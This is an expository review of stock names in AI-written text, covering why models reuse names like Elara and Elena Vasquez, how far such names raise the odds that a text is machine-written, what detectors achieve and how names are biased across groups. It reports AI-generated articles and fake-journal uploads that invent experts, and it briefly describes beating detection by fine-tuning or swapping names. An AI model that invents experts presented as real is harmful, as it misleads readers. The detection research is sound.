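Almost none of the cake documents mention Rodriguez, so it is hard to explain the name as simply inherited from them. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that a different version of Claude, or a later rewriting step, added the name to text that the released documents don't reflect, but they can't verify this. Tuning may instead have taught the models to write documents that quote an expert, and the models then supplied a name they already tended to produce.

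This second possibility can't account for everything. The Roman concrete documents were written to include a Dr. Marina Castelletti, who appears in 98.9% of them and in none of the other sets. Her name also appeared in generated texts about concrete, and a model is very unlikely to have come up with it independently. So tuning does transmit names, at least when the training material is narrow and the decoding method amplifies what changed. It remains to be measured how strongly this happens in an ordinary chat, after training on millions of varied examples.

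Inheriting names from training examples written by other models would explain why rival companies' models write such similar stories. A new model's default names should then resemble those of the model that wrote its examples, and the differences between Gemini's Elias and GPT's Mara would come from different training mixtures. But inheritance can't explain how the first model acquired the name Elara. Games, science fiction or a pleasant sound might have given the name a small initial advantage, which later rounds of training enlarged.

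### Experiments that would separate the explanations

One useful test requires no new training. Researchers could have the released copy of Olmo 3 from each training stage write several thousand stories, then count the names that appear. They would have to give the base model the opening line of a story instead of a request.

If science fiction or game wikis are responsible, Elara, Thorne and Voss should already be far too common in the base model's stories. If the model inherited the names from example answers, their frequency should jump after imitation training, and if raters like them, it should rise further after preference tuning. If the model is avoiding copyrighted and adult material, fan fiction should become less common at the same training stage that lighthouses become more common.

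A more decisive experiment would replace every Elara in the imitation data with another rare name and train the model again. If the model then gave its heroines the substitute name, the imitation data would be the source. If it still called them Elara, the name would have to come from the web text or later training. Making the same replacement in the preference data alone would then show whether that stage has a separate effect.

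## Can a default detail show that one text was machine-written?

An editor who finds a developer named Marcus Chen in a submitted story has only one text to go on, and wants to know who wrote it. The name points to a machine only if four things are true:

1. Models often use the name in this kind of text.
2. Human writers seldom use it in the same kind of text.
3. The name still turns up if somebody switches models, words the request differently or edits the result.
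4. Machine-written texts are not too rare among those the editor receives.

### Emily, Sarah and five expert readers

The best evidence on names in non-fiction comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (January 2025). Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer took 150 articles from eight American publications and had a model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. The prompt asked for quotations from relevant experts, so the model had to name some. Emily or Sarah appeared in 19 of the 30 articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o (63.3%) and 21 of the 30 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (70%).

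Five people who regularly use language models for writing and editing then judged all 300 articles. By majority vote, they caught 149 of the 150 machine-written articles and flagged none of the human ones. Four people without that experience did little better than chance on the first 60. The researchers had picked the five for their accuracy, partly on those same 60 articles, so an ordinary editor would probably do worse.

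Names played a small part in this success. Only one of the five used stock names as a clue. One explanation included the joke that Dr. Emily Carter "by now has more than a lifetime's worth of qualifications". Over the whole study, names and titles came up in 11.7% of the explanations and vocabulary in 53.1%.

The study predates Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, so its percentages come from models that few people would now use to write an article.

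### How far one name moves the odds

The likelihood ratio is the number of times more often a clue occurs in machine-written than in human-written text. It converts the odds before seeing the clue into the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × P(clue | machine) / P(clue | human).

Russell and colleagues do not report what share of their human articles mention an Emily or a Sarah. If the share were 5%, the ratio for GPT-4o would be 63.3 / 5, or about 12.7.

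If an editor receives 1,000 articles, 50 of them written by GPT-4o, about 32 of the 50 will contain one of the names, but so will about 48 of the 950 human articles. Finding one of the names in an article therefore raises the chance that it is machine-written from 5% to 40%, and an editor who rejected every article containing one would reject more human articles than machine-written ones. If GPT-4o had written half of the 1,000, finding one of the names would raise the chance from 50% to 93%.

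The result depends heavily on the assumed 5%.

| Human articles with either name (assumed) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of machine authorship, if 5% before | If 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63 | 77% | 98% |
| 5% | 12.7 | 40% | 93% |
| 10% | 6.3 | 25% | 86% |

The machine rate is also uncertain, since 19 articles out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 78%. But this uncertainty affects the ratio much less than the unknown human rate does.

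If neither name appears, the editor learns much less. Under the same assumptions, 36.7% of GPT-4o's articles and 95% of human articles lack both names, a ratio of 0.39, so an even chance of machine authorship falls to 28%. The absence of both names is therefore only weak evidence that a person wrote the article, though one reader gave a human article "bonus points for none of them being named Emily". It would be no evidence if people who pass off machine text had learned to change the names.

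### Names that people hardly ever use

For fiction, the human rate has been measured. Hamilton and Mimno found Elias in about a quarter of their machine-written stories and in 50 of 272,600 human stories from Reddit, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1,400. Elara appeared in three of the human stories, and its ratio is about 12,000. Stories in the two collections are fairly similar in length, at roughly 640 and 675 words per story. Length matters because a longer text has more chances to contain any given name, so a novel with a hundred named characters could easily include an Elias.

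Taken at face value, a ratio of 12,000 would mean that a story containing the name Elara had a 99% chance of being machine-written, even if only one story in a hundred were.

However, the machine rate comes from requests as bare as "Write a story", and someone preparing a competition entry would probably specify more. The rate is also an average over four models, and most uses of "Elara" came from Olmo. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the name only about 80 times as often as the Reddit writers did.

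A more basic difficulty is that a very high ratio requires that almost no human writers use the name, so a few who borrow it from a chatbot can bring the ratio down. Suppose one human-written story in a thousand now has an Elara because the author asked a model for a name or saw it in another book. The ratio drops from 12,000 to about 130, and the story with a 1% prior chance of being machine-written now has a 57% chance. Nobody has measured how often writers do this. Brzozowski and Chung cite a count of more than 62 books on Amazon involving the name Elara Voss, but the count doesn't separate machine-written books from those whose human authors adopted the name.

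A longer list of suspicious words catches more machine text but also more human text. At least one of Hamilton and Mimno's eleven words appears in 88.3% of the machine stories and in at most 1.4% of the Reddit stories, so a match is at least 62 times as likely in a machine story. That ratio is far lower than the one for Elara alone, because the list also includes occupations such as baker and mayor. Their extended list of 61 words covers 98% of the machine stories, but it contains Sarah, Thomas and "village", so an editor who used it would suspect many human writers.

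### Another model, another prompt, an edited text

A model can easily avoid stock names. In the expert-reader study, OpenAI's o1-pro already tended to use the names of real people rather than invented ones. The only machine-written article that fooled most of the readers was by o1-pro, and it attributes quotations about a possible ninth planet to real astronomers, including Konstantin Batygin of Caltech. The real names may not have misled those readers, because they had mainly looked for telltale vocabulary and sentence structure, but searching for stock names would not have helped them.

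More recent evidence suggests that stock names are now mainly a sign of Gemini. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), 34 models from 11 companies wrote stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and other models tried to name the company behind each text and explain their choice. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both listed "common default names" as typical of Gemini. Neither listed them for Claude or GPT, and both described GPT's news articles as short on invented specifics. These explanations cover only what sets one company's texts apart, so other companies' models may still use stock names, but less conspicuously. Default names also change between versions of the same model, so any list of them goes out of date.

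Changing the request can have a similar effect. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested several countermeasures. With one of them, a model's most frequent names appeared 3 to 13 times in 200 stories, compared with 30 to 75 times for the most repetitive models without it. Elara fell to six appearances for one OpenAI model, and no new name became common enough to replace it as a clue.

The simplest way to remove the clue is to search for the name and replace it, which leaves nothing for a reader who relies on names alone. The expert-reader study shows that other evidence remains. In one round, GPT-4o had to take its names from the corresponding human article and then paraphrase its own text sentence by sentence. In another, o1-pro received a guide to the signs of machine writing, with an instruction to avoid common AI names. The readers' majority vote still identified all 30 machine-written articles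 in each round.

### How common machine text is to begin with

The prior chance that a text is machine-written varies widely between kinds of text. Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 recent peer reviews from journals that publish them, and the commercial detector Pangram labelled 770 as AI-generated. Among their 206 recent stories, mostly from literary magazines, the number was negligible. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) cites a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon, of which Pangram flagged nearly 20% as largely AI-generated.

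The same name can justify much more suspicion in one setting than in another, because the starting chance that a text was machine-written differs. A name with a ratio of 12.7 would raise a 20% chance to 76%, but it would raise a 1% chance, which may be too high an estimate for a literary magazine, to only 11%. The 12.7 figure comes from news-style articles and may not apply to novels.

The prior also has to be set without using the clue. If an editor guesses that a story is probably machine-written because a character is named Elara, and then multiplies by the ratio for Elara, the editor has counted the name twice.

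### Several clues from one text

Most people who suspect that a text was machine-written point to more than one clue, such as a stock name, a tidy ending and an overused word. Multiplying the clues' likelihood ratios is correct only if the clues are independent among machine texts and also among human texts, which is rarely true.

Suppose a second clue, an expert with the title "Dr.", is as frequent as the first, appearing in 63.3% of machine articles and 5% of human ones. Both clues are more likely in an article that quotes scientists, whoever wrote it, so multiplying their ratios can overstate the evidence. The product is 160, which would raise a 5% chance of machine authorship to 89%. If the clues occur together in 50% of machine articles and 2.5% of human ones, the true ratio for the pair is 20 and the chance is 51%. Multiplying can also understate the evidence, as when a model nearly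 always joins two names that people almost never join.

*StoryScope* offers a measured example of how much clues overlap. It leaves names and wording aside and looks at how stories are built. The researchers took 10,272 human stories from published anthologies, had a model work out a writing prompt for each, and gave the prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, then answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time and whether the narrator explains the theme. A classifier trained on the 257 questions that did not concern style reached a macro-F1 of 93.2%. (F1 combines the share of a class that a classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right, and macro-F1 averages this over the human and machine classes.)

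Individually, the clues are weak. Here are a few of them, with the ratio in favour of whichever side shows the feature more.

| Feature of the story | Human stories | Machine stories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific work or author | 47% | 24% | 2.0 for human |
| Addresses the reader directly | 28% | 7% | 4.0 for human |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% | 1.5 for machine |
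| Conveys emotion mainly through the body | 38% | 81% | 2.1 for machine |

The questions fall into nine groups, such as plot, setting and characters. A classifier with only the questions about characters scored 80.2%, but removing those questions from the full set lowered the score by just 1.2 points, and removing any other group lowered it no further. The groups evidently carry much of the same information. A reader who multiplies ratios by hand cannot learn these overlaps the way a trained classifier can from thousands of examples.

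Structural clues survive editing better than names. When the researchers had 278 of Gemini's stories rewritten to remove clichés and purple prose, the score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. An author can replace the name Elara in seconds, but adding flashbacks and a morally doubtful hero means rewriting much of the story.

Even so, 93.2% is not good enough to accuse anyone. The published scores imply that the classifier mistook roughly 11% of the human stories for machine-written ones, and about 2% of the machine stories for human ones. A verdict of "machine" is therefore between 8 and 9 times as likely for a machine story as for a human one, a slightly lower ratio than for Emily or Sarah in the example above. The classifier does have the advantage of giving a verdict on every story. But its training and test stories came from the same five models, so it might do worse on stories from other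 models.

### What commercial detectors achieve

Classifiers that use the full text do much better. In *StoryScope*, three of them scored between 99.7% and 99.9%, although Binoculars, a detector not trained on these stories, scored only 55.9%.

Desai and colleagues published the newest broad comparison of detectors on 1 December 2026. One of them works for Pangram Labs, which makes Pangram 4.1, one of the detectors tested. The comparison used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Among 9,687 English documents that the researchers trusted to be human-written, Pangram flagged none as AI-generated and Gemini flagged one.

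Pangram raised no false alarms in 9,687 texts, so its true false-alarm rate on such texts is probably below 0.03%, which would make the likelihood ratio for its verdict at least about 3,000. That is much stronger evidence than a stock name such as Emily. The name also adds little to the verdict, which is already based on the whole text, including the name.

The figures apply only to texts like those in the test. The researchers left non-English documents out of the false-alarm count because they suspected machine translation. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram considered human, though a few of these may be machine-written. Text that a person planned and a model wrote or polished is harder to detect. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on a smaller sample, recognised the prose as AI-written in 81% of such cases. Pangram has no score here because it uses a different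 definition of AI editing.

Detection can also be evaded deliberately. *StoryScope* cites an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model to imitate human style cut the detection rate for creative writing from 97% to 3%. A "human" verdict is therefore weak evidence of human authorship when someone may have been determined to hide the source.

### Whom the clue would wrongly accuse

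In May 2026, critics accused a Commonwealth Short Story Prize entrant of using AI. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people ridiculed this way of investigating. The author was later cleared of misconduct and won the overall prize. The organisers said they do not screen entries for AI and will not until a reliable enough tool exists, according to The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster*. In March 2026, the publisher Hachette had withdrawn the horror novel *Shy Girl* after a detector flagged about 78% of it as AI-generated. I know of no sign that names decided either case, but both show that an accusation of AI use can put a prize or a book's publication at risk.

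Reporters don't choose their experts' names, and Emily and Sarah are ordinary names for American scientists. Voss, a surname Claude gives to spaceship pilots, also belongs to real people, including Jochen Voss, whose lists are used throughout this subject. In non-fiction, checking whether the quoted person exists and said the words is a better test than counting names. An invented expert is a serious fault whether a person or a machine wrote the article, but if a quoted Dr. Sarah Thompson is real, her name is no reason for suspicion.

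Human novelists also reuse names. The name Mara appears in 110 of the Reddit stories, more than twice as many as Elias. There is no count of Marcus Chen for human-written text, so nobody can say how suspicious an editor should be of that name.

The hardest case is a writer who takes only the name from a machine. Voss's prompt asked for a name for a character in a novel, and a novelist could use the answer and still write every sentence alone. The name would then be evidence that the writer used AI, but it could mislead a reader into thinking AI wrote the text. Desai and colleagues separate the two by asking who had a text's ideas and who wrote its prose. Given a fable about a lantern and a firefly that a person had written from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI, citing a "concentration of stock choices", and the prose to a human, citing its grammatical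 slips. On texts of this kind, models' rates of recognising the AI ideas ranged from 30% for Gemini 4 Argon to 98% for Fable 5.2, while Pangram correctly labelled the prose as human in 96% of them.

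## Using default names to trace machine text and date it

A fact-checker who suspects a whole website can combine weak clues from many texts. Under the figures assumed earlier for news-style articles, an Emily or a Sarah appears in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 5% of human ones, so one match raises a 1% chance of machine authorship to only 11%. But if six of the site's ten articles contain one of the names, the evidence is much stronger. Each match multiplies the odds by 12.7 and each miss by 0.39, so the ten articles together multiply them by about 90,000 and raise the chance from 1% to 99.9%.

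This assumes the ten articles are independent. A human reporter who covers one laboratory and repeatedly quotes its real director, Sarah, would produce the same matches, so the fact-checker should count the different people named Sarah rather than the articles that mention one.

The clue can also measure how much of a large collection is machine-written, without identifying any single item. If 170 of 1,000 articles contain an Emily or a Sarah, the machine-written share m satisfies

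0.633m + 0.05(1 − m) = 0.17,

which gives 21%, with a sampling error of about 4 points either way. The unknown human rate matters about as much. If it were 8% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall to 16%.

### Two names on one page

Nobody has measured how often these names appear in human writing, but suppose Elena Vasquez is on one human-written web page in 100,000 and Marcus Chen is on one in 20,000. If the names occur independently, both appear on one page in two billion. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, used both names in 23% of its answers when researchers asked it for two invented experts. A page with both names would then be hundreds of millions of times as likely to come from that model as from a person.

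That ratio is too large to be credible, because both names can appear on a page written by a human. Two real colleagues with these names may share a staff page, a conference programme may include both among hundreds of people, and a novelist may have taken both from a chatbot. If the pair appears on one human-written page in a million, the ratio falls to 230,000. The ratio for Elena Vasquez alone, a name Sonnet 4 used in 60% of the same answers, would be 60,000. The pair is still the stronger clue, but by a factor of about four rather than thousands.

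### The ghost couple

The 23% comes from *The Ghost Couple* (June 2026). After finding the name Elena Rodriguez in the output of models tuned on Claude's writing, Brzozowski and Chung searched for her online and noticed that other invented experts kept appearing. They then tested nine versions of Claude, ten of GPT and one of Gemini between March and May 2026. One set of 30 prompts asked for a single invented expert, for example in a press release or a thriller. A second set asked for two experts and a third for three, though not every model received every set.

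| Family | Favourite names | Highest rate for the lead name | Highest rate for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen | 67% | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne, Lena Petrova | 93% | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss, with no regular partner | 23% | – |

Some Claude models add a third expert, Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo. When prompted for three people, Claude Opus 4 gave the full trio in 20% of its answers and Sonnet 4 in none, although Anthropic released both models in the same month.

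Only Claude has version-by-version results. The last column below shows how often the two names would coincide if the model chose them independently.

| Claude version | Vasquez, one expert requested | Vasquez, two requested | Chen, two requested | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 60% | 30% | 23% | 18% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 37% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
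| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 27% | 23% | 10% | 6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 13% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 13% | 3% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 7% | 3% | 3% | 0.2% |

The two names seem to go together, but only about twice as often as they would by chance. Over all nine versions, they coincide 26 times against an expected 13, and the prompts may explain part of that difference. A prompt that asks directly for two names leaves more room for both than one that asks for a scene in a laboratory. Brzozowski and Chung write that such pairs "far exceed chance", but this isn't true of Sonnet 4, the model with the highest pair rate. It used both names in 7 answers, where independent choices would give 5.4 on average and 7 or more about one time in five. The pair is useful to an investigator mainly because human writers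 rarely use it.

### Whether the names identify a version

With 30 prompts, a result of 66% is compatible with a true rate from 49% to 81%, and 6% with a rate from 2% to 21%. Those ranges do not overlap, so Elena Vasquez really did become rarer in the Sonnet models, but the whole drop came in one release, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. In the Opus models, the rate went from 30% to 16%, back to 30%, then to 23% and 10%, and even the drop from the first to the last could be due to chance.

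The paper infers from the decline that Anthropic deliberately suppressed the names when it released new models. It cites no statement from the company, and ordinary changes in the training data could have the same effect. Opus 4 still produced the name Elena Rodriguez in 16% of its answers, but no version released from September 2025 onwards produced it. Brzozowski and Chung describe this as one generation's default replacing the last, as one would expect if defaults drift whether or not anybody intervenes.

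Voss gives a stronger reason to doubt that the name was removed deliberately. Sonnet 4.5 never mentioned Marcus Chen in its 30 answers about a single expert, yet it gave that name to all 100 of Voss's software developers. A company trying to remove the name would probably have caught this. The contrast also shows that how often a name appears depends on both the model and the prompt. Brzozowski and Chung asked mostly for scientists, so their figures are weak evidence of how often Claude would use the same names for customers in an advertisement.

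404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (August 2026) reports that papers listing Elena Vasquez as an author were likely generated by Sonnet 4, but the table doesn't support that attribution. If all nine Claude versions had written equal numbers of texts, Sonnet 4 would account for 31% of those that named her. It would be the most likely version, but a text naming her would still probably come from one of the other eight.

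Attributing text to a model family is more promising, but the paper doesn't report how often GPT or Gemini produces Elena Vasquez. Even a name that never appears in 30 answers could have a true rate of nearly 10%. Elara Voss is a poor marker for GPT because three of Voss's 100 protagonists from Claude Sonnet 4.5 have that name. The surname is also a poor marker, because Kaelen Voss became one of a Gemini model's most common names when Mozo Quesada and colleagues steered it away from its usual ones.

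### Looking for the names online

Brzozowski and Chung next searched Google for the names. Of 515 addresses returned for the Claude couple, 460 (89%) had both names in the title or description. The figure was 62% for the Gemini couple and 100% for Elara Voss. Because the searches were for those names, the percentages mostly measure how well Google matched the query. The researchers ran no comparable searches of the open web for other pairs of names, which they would have needed to show that these names are unusually common online.

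The individual pages are more informative, because some contain other signs of fabrication. The faculty page of a website about reasoning shows a Dr Elena Vasquez beside a feather quill that floats above her desk. The staff page of a Toronto therapy practice loads its portraits from a public stock-photo site, so they do not show the named therapists, though a careless web designer could also have used stock photos for real therapists.

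A name can also spread through website templates, without a model. A testimonial block in the marketplace of Framer, a website builder, comes with placeholder praise attributed to Elena Vasquez, a brand strategist. Anyone who installs the block and forgets to edit it publishes her name. At most, the name is then evidence of where the template came from and when, not of who wrote the rest of the site.

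### The journals on Zenodo

Better evidence comes from Zenodo, an open archive run by the physics laboratory CERN. Anyone can upload a paper there and receive a DOI, the permanent identifier that scholarly databases use. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journal titles, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, and found 1,661 records. Six were real papers from a journal with a similar name, and the other 1,655 had DOIs issued through Zenodo.

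Neither title has an entry in Crossref, the main registry of journal articles. Websites under both names publish papers, but they list registration numbers that are not theirs, including one that belongs to a real Chinese journal. The Zenodo records give publication dates from 2020 to 2023. However, the DOI registry's timestamps, which uploaders can't edit, show that 99% of the DOIs date from March and April 2026. The paper counts 991 uploads in March and 666 in April (together two more than its stated total), or more than 25 a day.

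The late timestamps are suspicious because the journals are fake, none of the records links to an original publication, and the upload rate suggests automation. A late timestamp alone would prove little, since an honest researcher may upload an old article years after it appeared. The paper treats all 1,655 records as "ghost-authored" based on this metadata. It doesn't report testing their text for machine authorship, although a human team is unlikely to have written so many.

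Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author, with 77 of the 1,655 papers. The researchers searched by journal title, not by her name, so the query can't have skewed this result the way it skewed the Google results. However, they found both journals through papers they had already collected by searching for default names. That could explain why she appears at all, but hardly why she ranks first.

Liam Chen is second, with 74 papers, followed by Sofia Jensen, Sofia Rodriguez and Julian Styles. None of those four had emerged as a default in the probes, nor had eight Italian-sounding authors with exactly 17 papers each. The probes therefore predicted one of the five leading names. Searching Zenodo for Elena Vasquez alone would have found fewer than 5% of the records. Her name was most useful as a lead, since the researchers used it to find the journals and then found the other records through those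 journals.

### Dating a text by its names

Brzozowski and Chung also propose using names to date text. On ResearchGate, a networking site where academics post their work, they found 436 publication pages linked to the default names, 239 of which had a date. They counted how many pages each month combined surnames such as Vasquez, Thorne and Voss, and did the same for a control group of similar surnames such as Ramirez, Fletcher and Weber. The control group stayed between 2 and 11 pages a month. Pages with the default surnames started at about that level and reached 62 in April 2026.

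Different search limits weaken the control. Searches for the default names could return up to 1,080 results, while searches for the control names stopped after the first page and could return about 150, so a steep rise in the control names would have been much harder to see.

All six surnames jumped in December 2025, whichever model family they belonged to. If the names dated the models, each should have become common some time after the release of the model that tends to produce it. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that the shared jump rules out separate release dates as the immediate cause, and suggest that many producers of fake papers started work at about the same time. They nevertheless present the seven months between the release of Sonnet 4 and the jump as the time a new model's names take to reach ResearchGate, an interpretation that fits poorly with names from three companies' models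 jumping in the same month.

One of the paper's own examples, a fake-looking article about farmers and markets, lists both Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne as authors and is dated October 2024, seven months before Anthropic released Sonnet 4. The paper argues that ResearchGate's dates record the upload. If so, the name Elena Vasquez was in use before any of the nine Claude versions in the table existed, and it cannot date a text to the period of Sonnet 4. If not, the dates don't show when the names spread.

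At best, a name gives the earliest date a text could have been generated, and only if we know which model first favoured that name. Nobody has published comparable counts for Claude models older than Sonnet 4.

### Fake experts with familiar names

The name Elena Vasquez has appeared in at least two deceptions that journalists investigated in 2026. In January, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. A website then claimed that his hospital had fired him for misconduct, and quoted the hospital's executive director, "Dr Elena Vasquez". Malashenko (2026), in *Fact Check*, traced the story to a spam operation in Vietnam that publishes AI-generated articles. She refuted the story without relying on the director's name. The article said Pretti worked at "Lakeshore Medical Center", but he worked at the Minneapolis veterans' hospital. It also got his age wrong and used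 a doctored photograph of another man.

The other case is Research Gold, a company that sold reviews of medical research and advertised them as "100% human-written, never AI". Its website named Dr Elena Vasquez as founder. According to 404 Media's *Company Offering ‘100% Human-Written, Never AI’ Medical Research Is Entirely AI* (August 2026), she and seven colleagues had AI-generated portraits and no publications or other online trace that matched their biographies. The site also listed real researchers, at least one of whom did not know it was using her name and photograph. A doctoral student who came across the site tipped off the reporter. Research Gold removed Vasquez after the story appeared.

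Sarah Chen, another name that Brzozowski and Chung tracked in Claude's output, appeared in June 2026 as a supposed staff member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Within two months, a site called News-USA Today had quoted her and four other EFF experts, none of whom existed. EFF could tell they were fake without knowing about default names because it knows its own staff. After EFF contacted the site, the site published another story quoting a made-up EFF executive director, according to the full post, which Techdirt republished as *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers*.

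The name didn't expose the fake in any of these cases, but 404 Media reports that Brzozowski later found the Pretti story by searching Google for the names. Real people called Elena Vasquez certainly exist, so Brzozowski and Chung looked for someone with that name in the stated field and at the stated institution. A reporter can make the same check in minutes, and it works equally well for an invented expert with an unusual name.

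### How the method wears out

Default names can change with each new model, a shift researchers call displacement. Brzozowski and Chung mention that Priya replaces Elena in Claude's later output, but they give no rates.

Nobody seems to have repeated the name probes on the models released since September 2026. The closest evidence comes from Desai and colleagues, who tested detectors on whole texts rather than names, including texts by models released up to October of that year. One detector, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the company behind almost every text by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. But it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, compared with 64% for three models released before mid-2025. It usually guessed an older model from the same company, probably because it had seen little writing by the new ones. If a detector can't identify the version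 from the full text, it is unlikely to do so from a pair of names.

The newer models may also leave fewer names to trace. According to Gemini 4 Argon, GPT's news articles contain few invented specifics, and Claude's attribute quotations to unnamed sources or to people identified only by their role.

Model families also become harder to tell apart when machine-written text ends up in training data. Brzozowski told 404 Media that attribution might soon become less accurate because text containing these names is flooding the web and reaching every company that collects it. Training one model on another's answers has a similar effect, as the spread of the name Elena Rodriguez to other companies' models showed. Desai and colleagues found that three of their detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Some of those errors may be guesses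 about an unfamiliar model. But the detectors also identified habits in these texts that they associate with Claude, such as dry wit, and found them far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Anthropic has accused the developers of both models of training on Claude's output.

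## Do default details misrepresent groups of people?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 named 100 plumbers for Voss. Judging by the names alone, 38 have Italian surnames, 23 Polish and 20 Irish. All 100 software developers are called Chen. A single novelist has no reason to object to a plumber called Frank Kowalski, but the same model answers many novelists, and together its answers link national origins to jobs far more closely than any real workforce does.

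### What counts as a representational harm

Most later work starts from a distinction that Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach drew in *The Problem With Bias* (2017). A system causes allocative harm when it unfairly denies members of a group an opportunity or a resource, such as a job or a loan. Representational harm comes from how a system depicts the group. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), Katzman, Wang and colleagues argue that this harm falls on the group as a whole, because depictions affect what people believe about the group and therefore its standing in society. Any suspicion an editor feels towards a real Elena Vasquez is a separate problem, because it affects her as an individual.

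*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists Crawford's five kinds of representational harm: stereotyping, underrepresentation, denigration, recognition (failing to recognise that a group exists) and ex-nomination (treating a dominant group as the norm that needs no name). Default names seldom insult anyone, so denigration matters less here. Three other harms need separate tests: stereotyping, which ties a group to a role; erasure, which leaves the group out; and flattening, which makes its members seem more alike than they are.

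| Form | What to compare | Example from Voss's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | The group's share of one role with its share of another | Chen is the surname of 100 developers and no plumbers |
| Erasure | The group's share of all characters with its share of a real population | None of the 100 protagonists has an African, Indian or Arabic surname |
| Flattening | Variety within the group with variety within other groups, or among its real members | All 139 characters with an East Asian surname are called Chen |

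The last example is the most extreme. Across the nine lists, every character with an East Asian surname has the same one, so the chance that two of them match is 1. The 17 characters with Spanish surnames have nine different ones, including Vasquez and Navarro, and the chance that two of them match is 0.14. Even in China, which has few surnames, the most common one belongs to fewer than one person in ten.

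Stereotyping and flattening overlap. Abbasi, Friedler and Scheidegger (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, define stereotyping as assigning to all members of a group characteristics that only a few share, which also flattens the group. A model can still do one without the other, for example by giving every profession the same share of Chinese characters but naming them all Marcus Chen.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) include positive and neutral stereotypes as well as negative ones. One example is the "model minority" image of Asian Americans, which a gifted programmer called Chen fits well. But their classification sorts single statements, such as "All [social group] are [characteristic]", and they say they did not take an approach based on distributions. A single answer that uses the name "Marcus Chen" makes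 no claim about Chinese people. The association appears only across many answers, so a filter that checks one output at a time would miss it.

### Who gets which role

For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) had five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) write 500,000 stories of at most 100 words between August and November 2023. The prompts never mentioned race or gender and covered 50 everyday situations at school, at work and between friends, partners or siblings. Each situation had a neutral version, such as an American student who excels in science, and a version with unequal characters, such as an American star student who mentors a struggling one.

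They estimated race from first names, mainly using the records of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their race. A Sarah counts as 74.9% white and a Maria as 72.3% Latina. To measure who ends up in the weaker position, they used the subordination ratio, which is a group's share of the weaker characters divided by its share of the stronger ones. The ratios below are for single names in the school stories, pooled over all five models.

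| Name | Neutral stories | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling / star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 | – |
| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 | 0.4 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |

The name Maria is a default detail of the kind Voss found, except that it rarely appears outside one role, the struggling student. The models wrote 75,000 stories about a star student and a struggling one, and they named the struggling student Maria in about 18% of them. In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria has recently moved from Mexico, and John tutors her in Spanish, her native language.

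The exceptions, Amari and Priya as star students, come only from PaLM 2. In the workplace stories, Priya appears 490 times as the weaker character and never as the stronger one. Shieh and colleagues also report much larger ratios for particular models, up to 1,308.6 for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories. The counts are a better guide, because a ratio that large mostly reflects a denominator close to zero.

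A weakness of these prompts is that they call the stronger character American but don't give the weaker one's origin, which may lead a model to make the weaker one foreign. Even then, the model evidently doesn't associate Maria or Ahmed with the American character, but the size of the effect would depend on the wording.

Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, looked at nationality in the same stories. Among those with unequal characters, 9,050 give somebody a nationality other than American. That person is the weaker character in 8,919 cases and the stronger in 145, a ratio of 61.5. The ratio exaggerates the models' preference, because the prompt had already made the stronger character American. A story could add another nationality only by making the teacher Italian American, for example, and Italy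 accounts for 42% of the 145. Nearly all of those stories are about cooking, and no African country appears among the 145.

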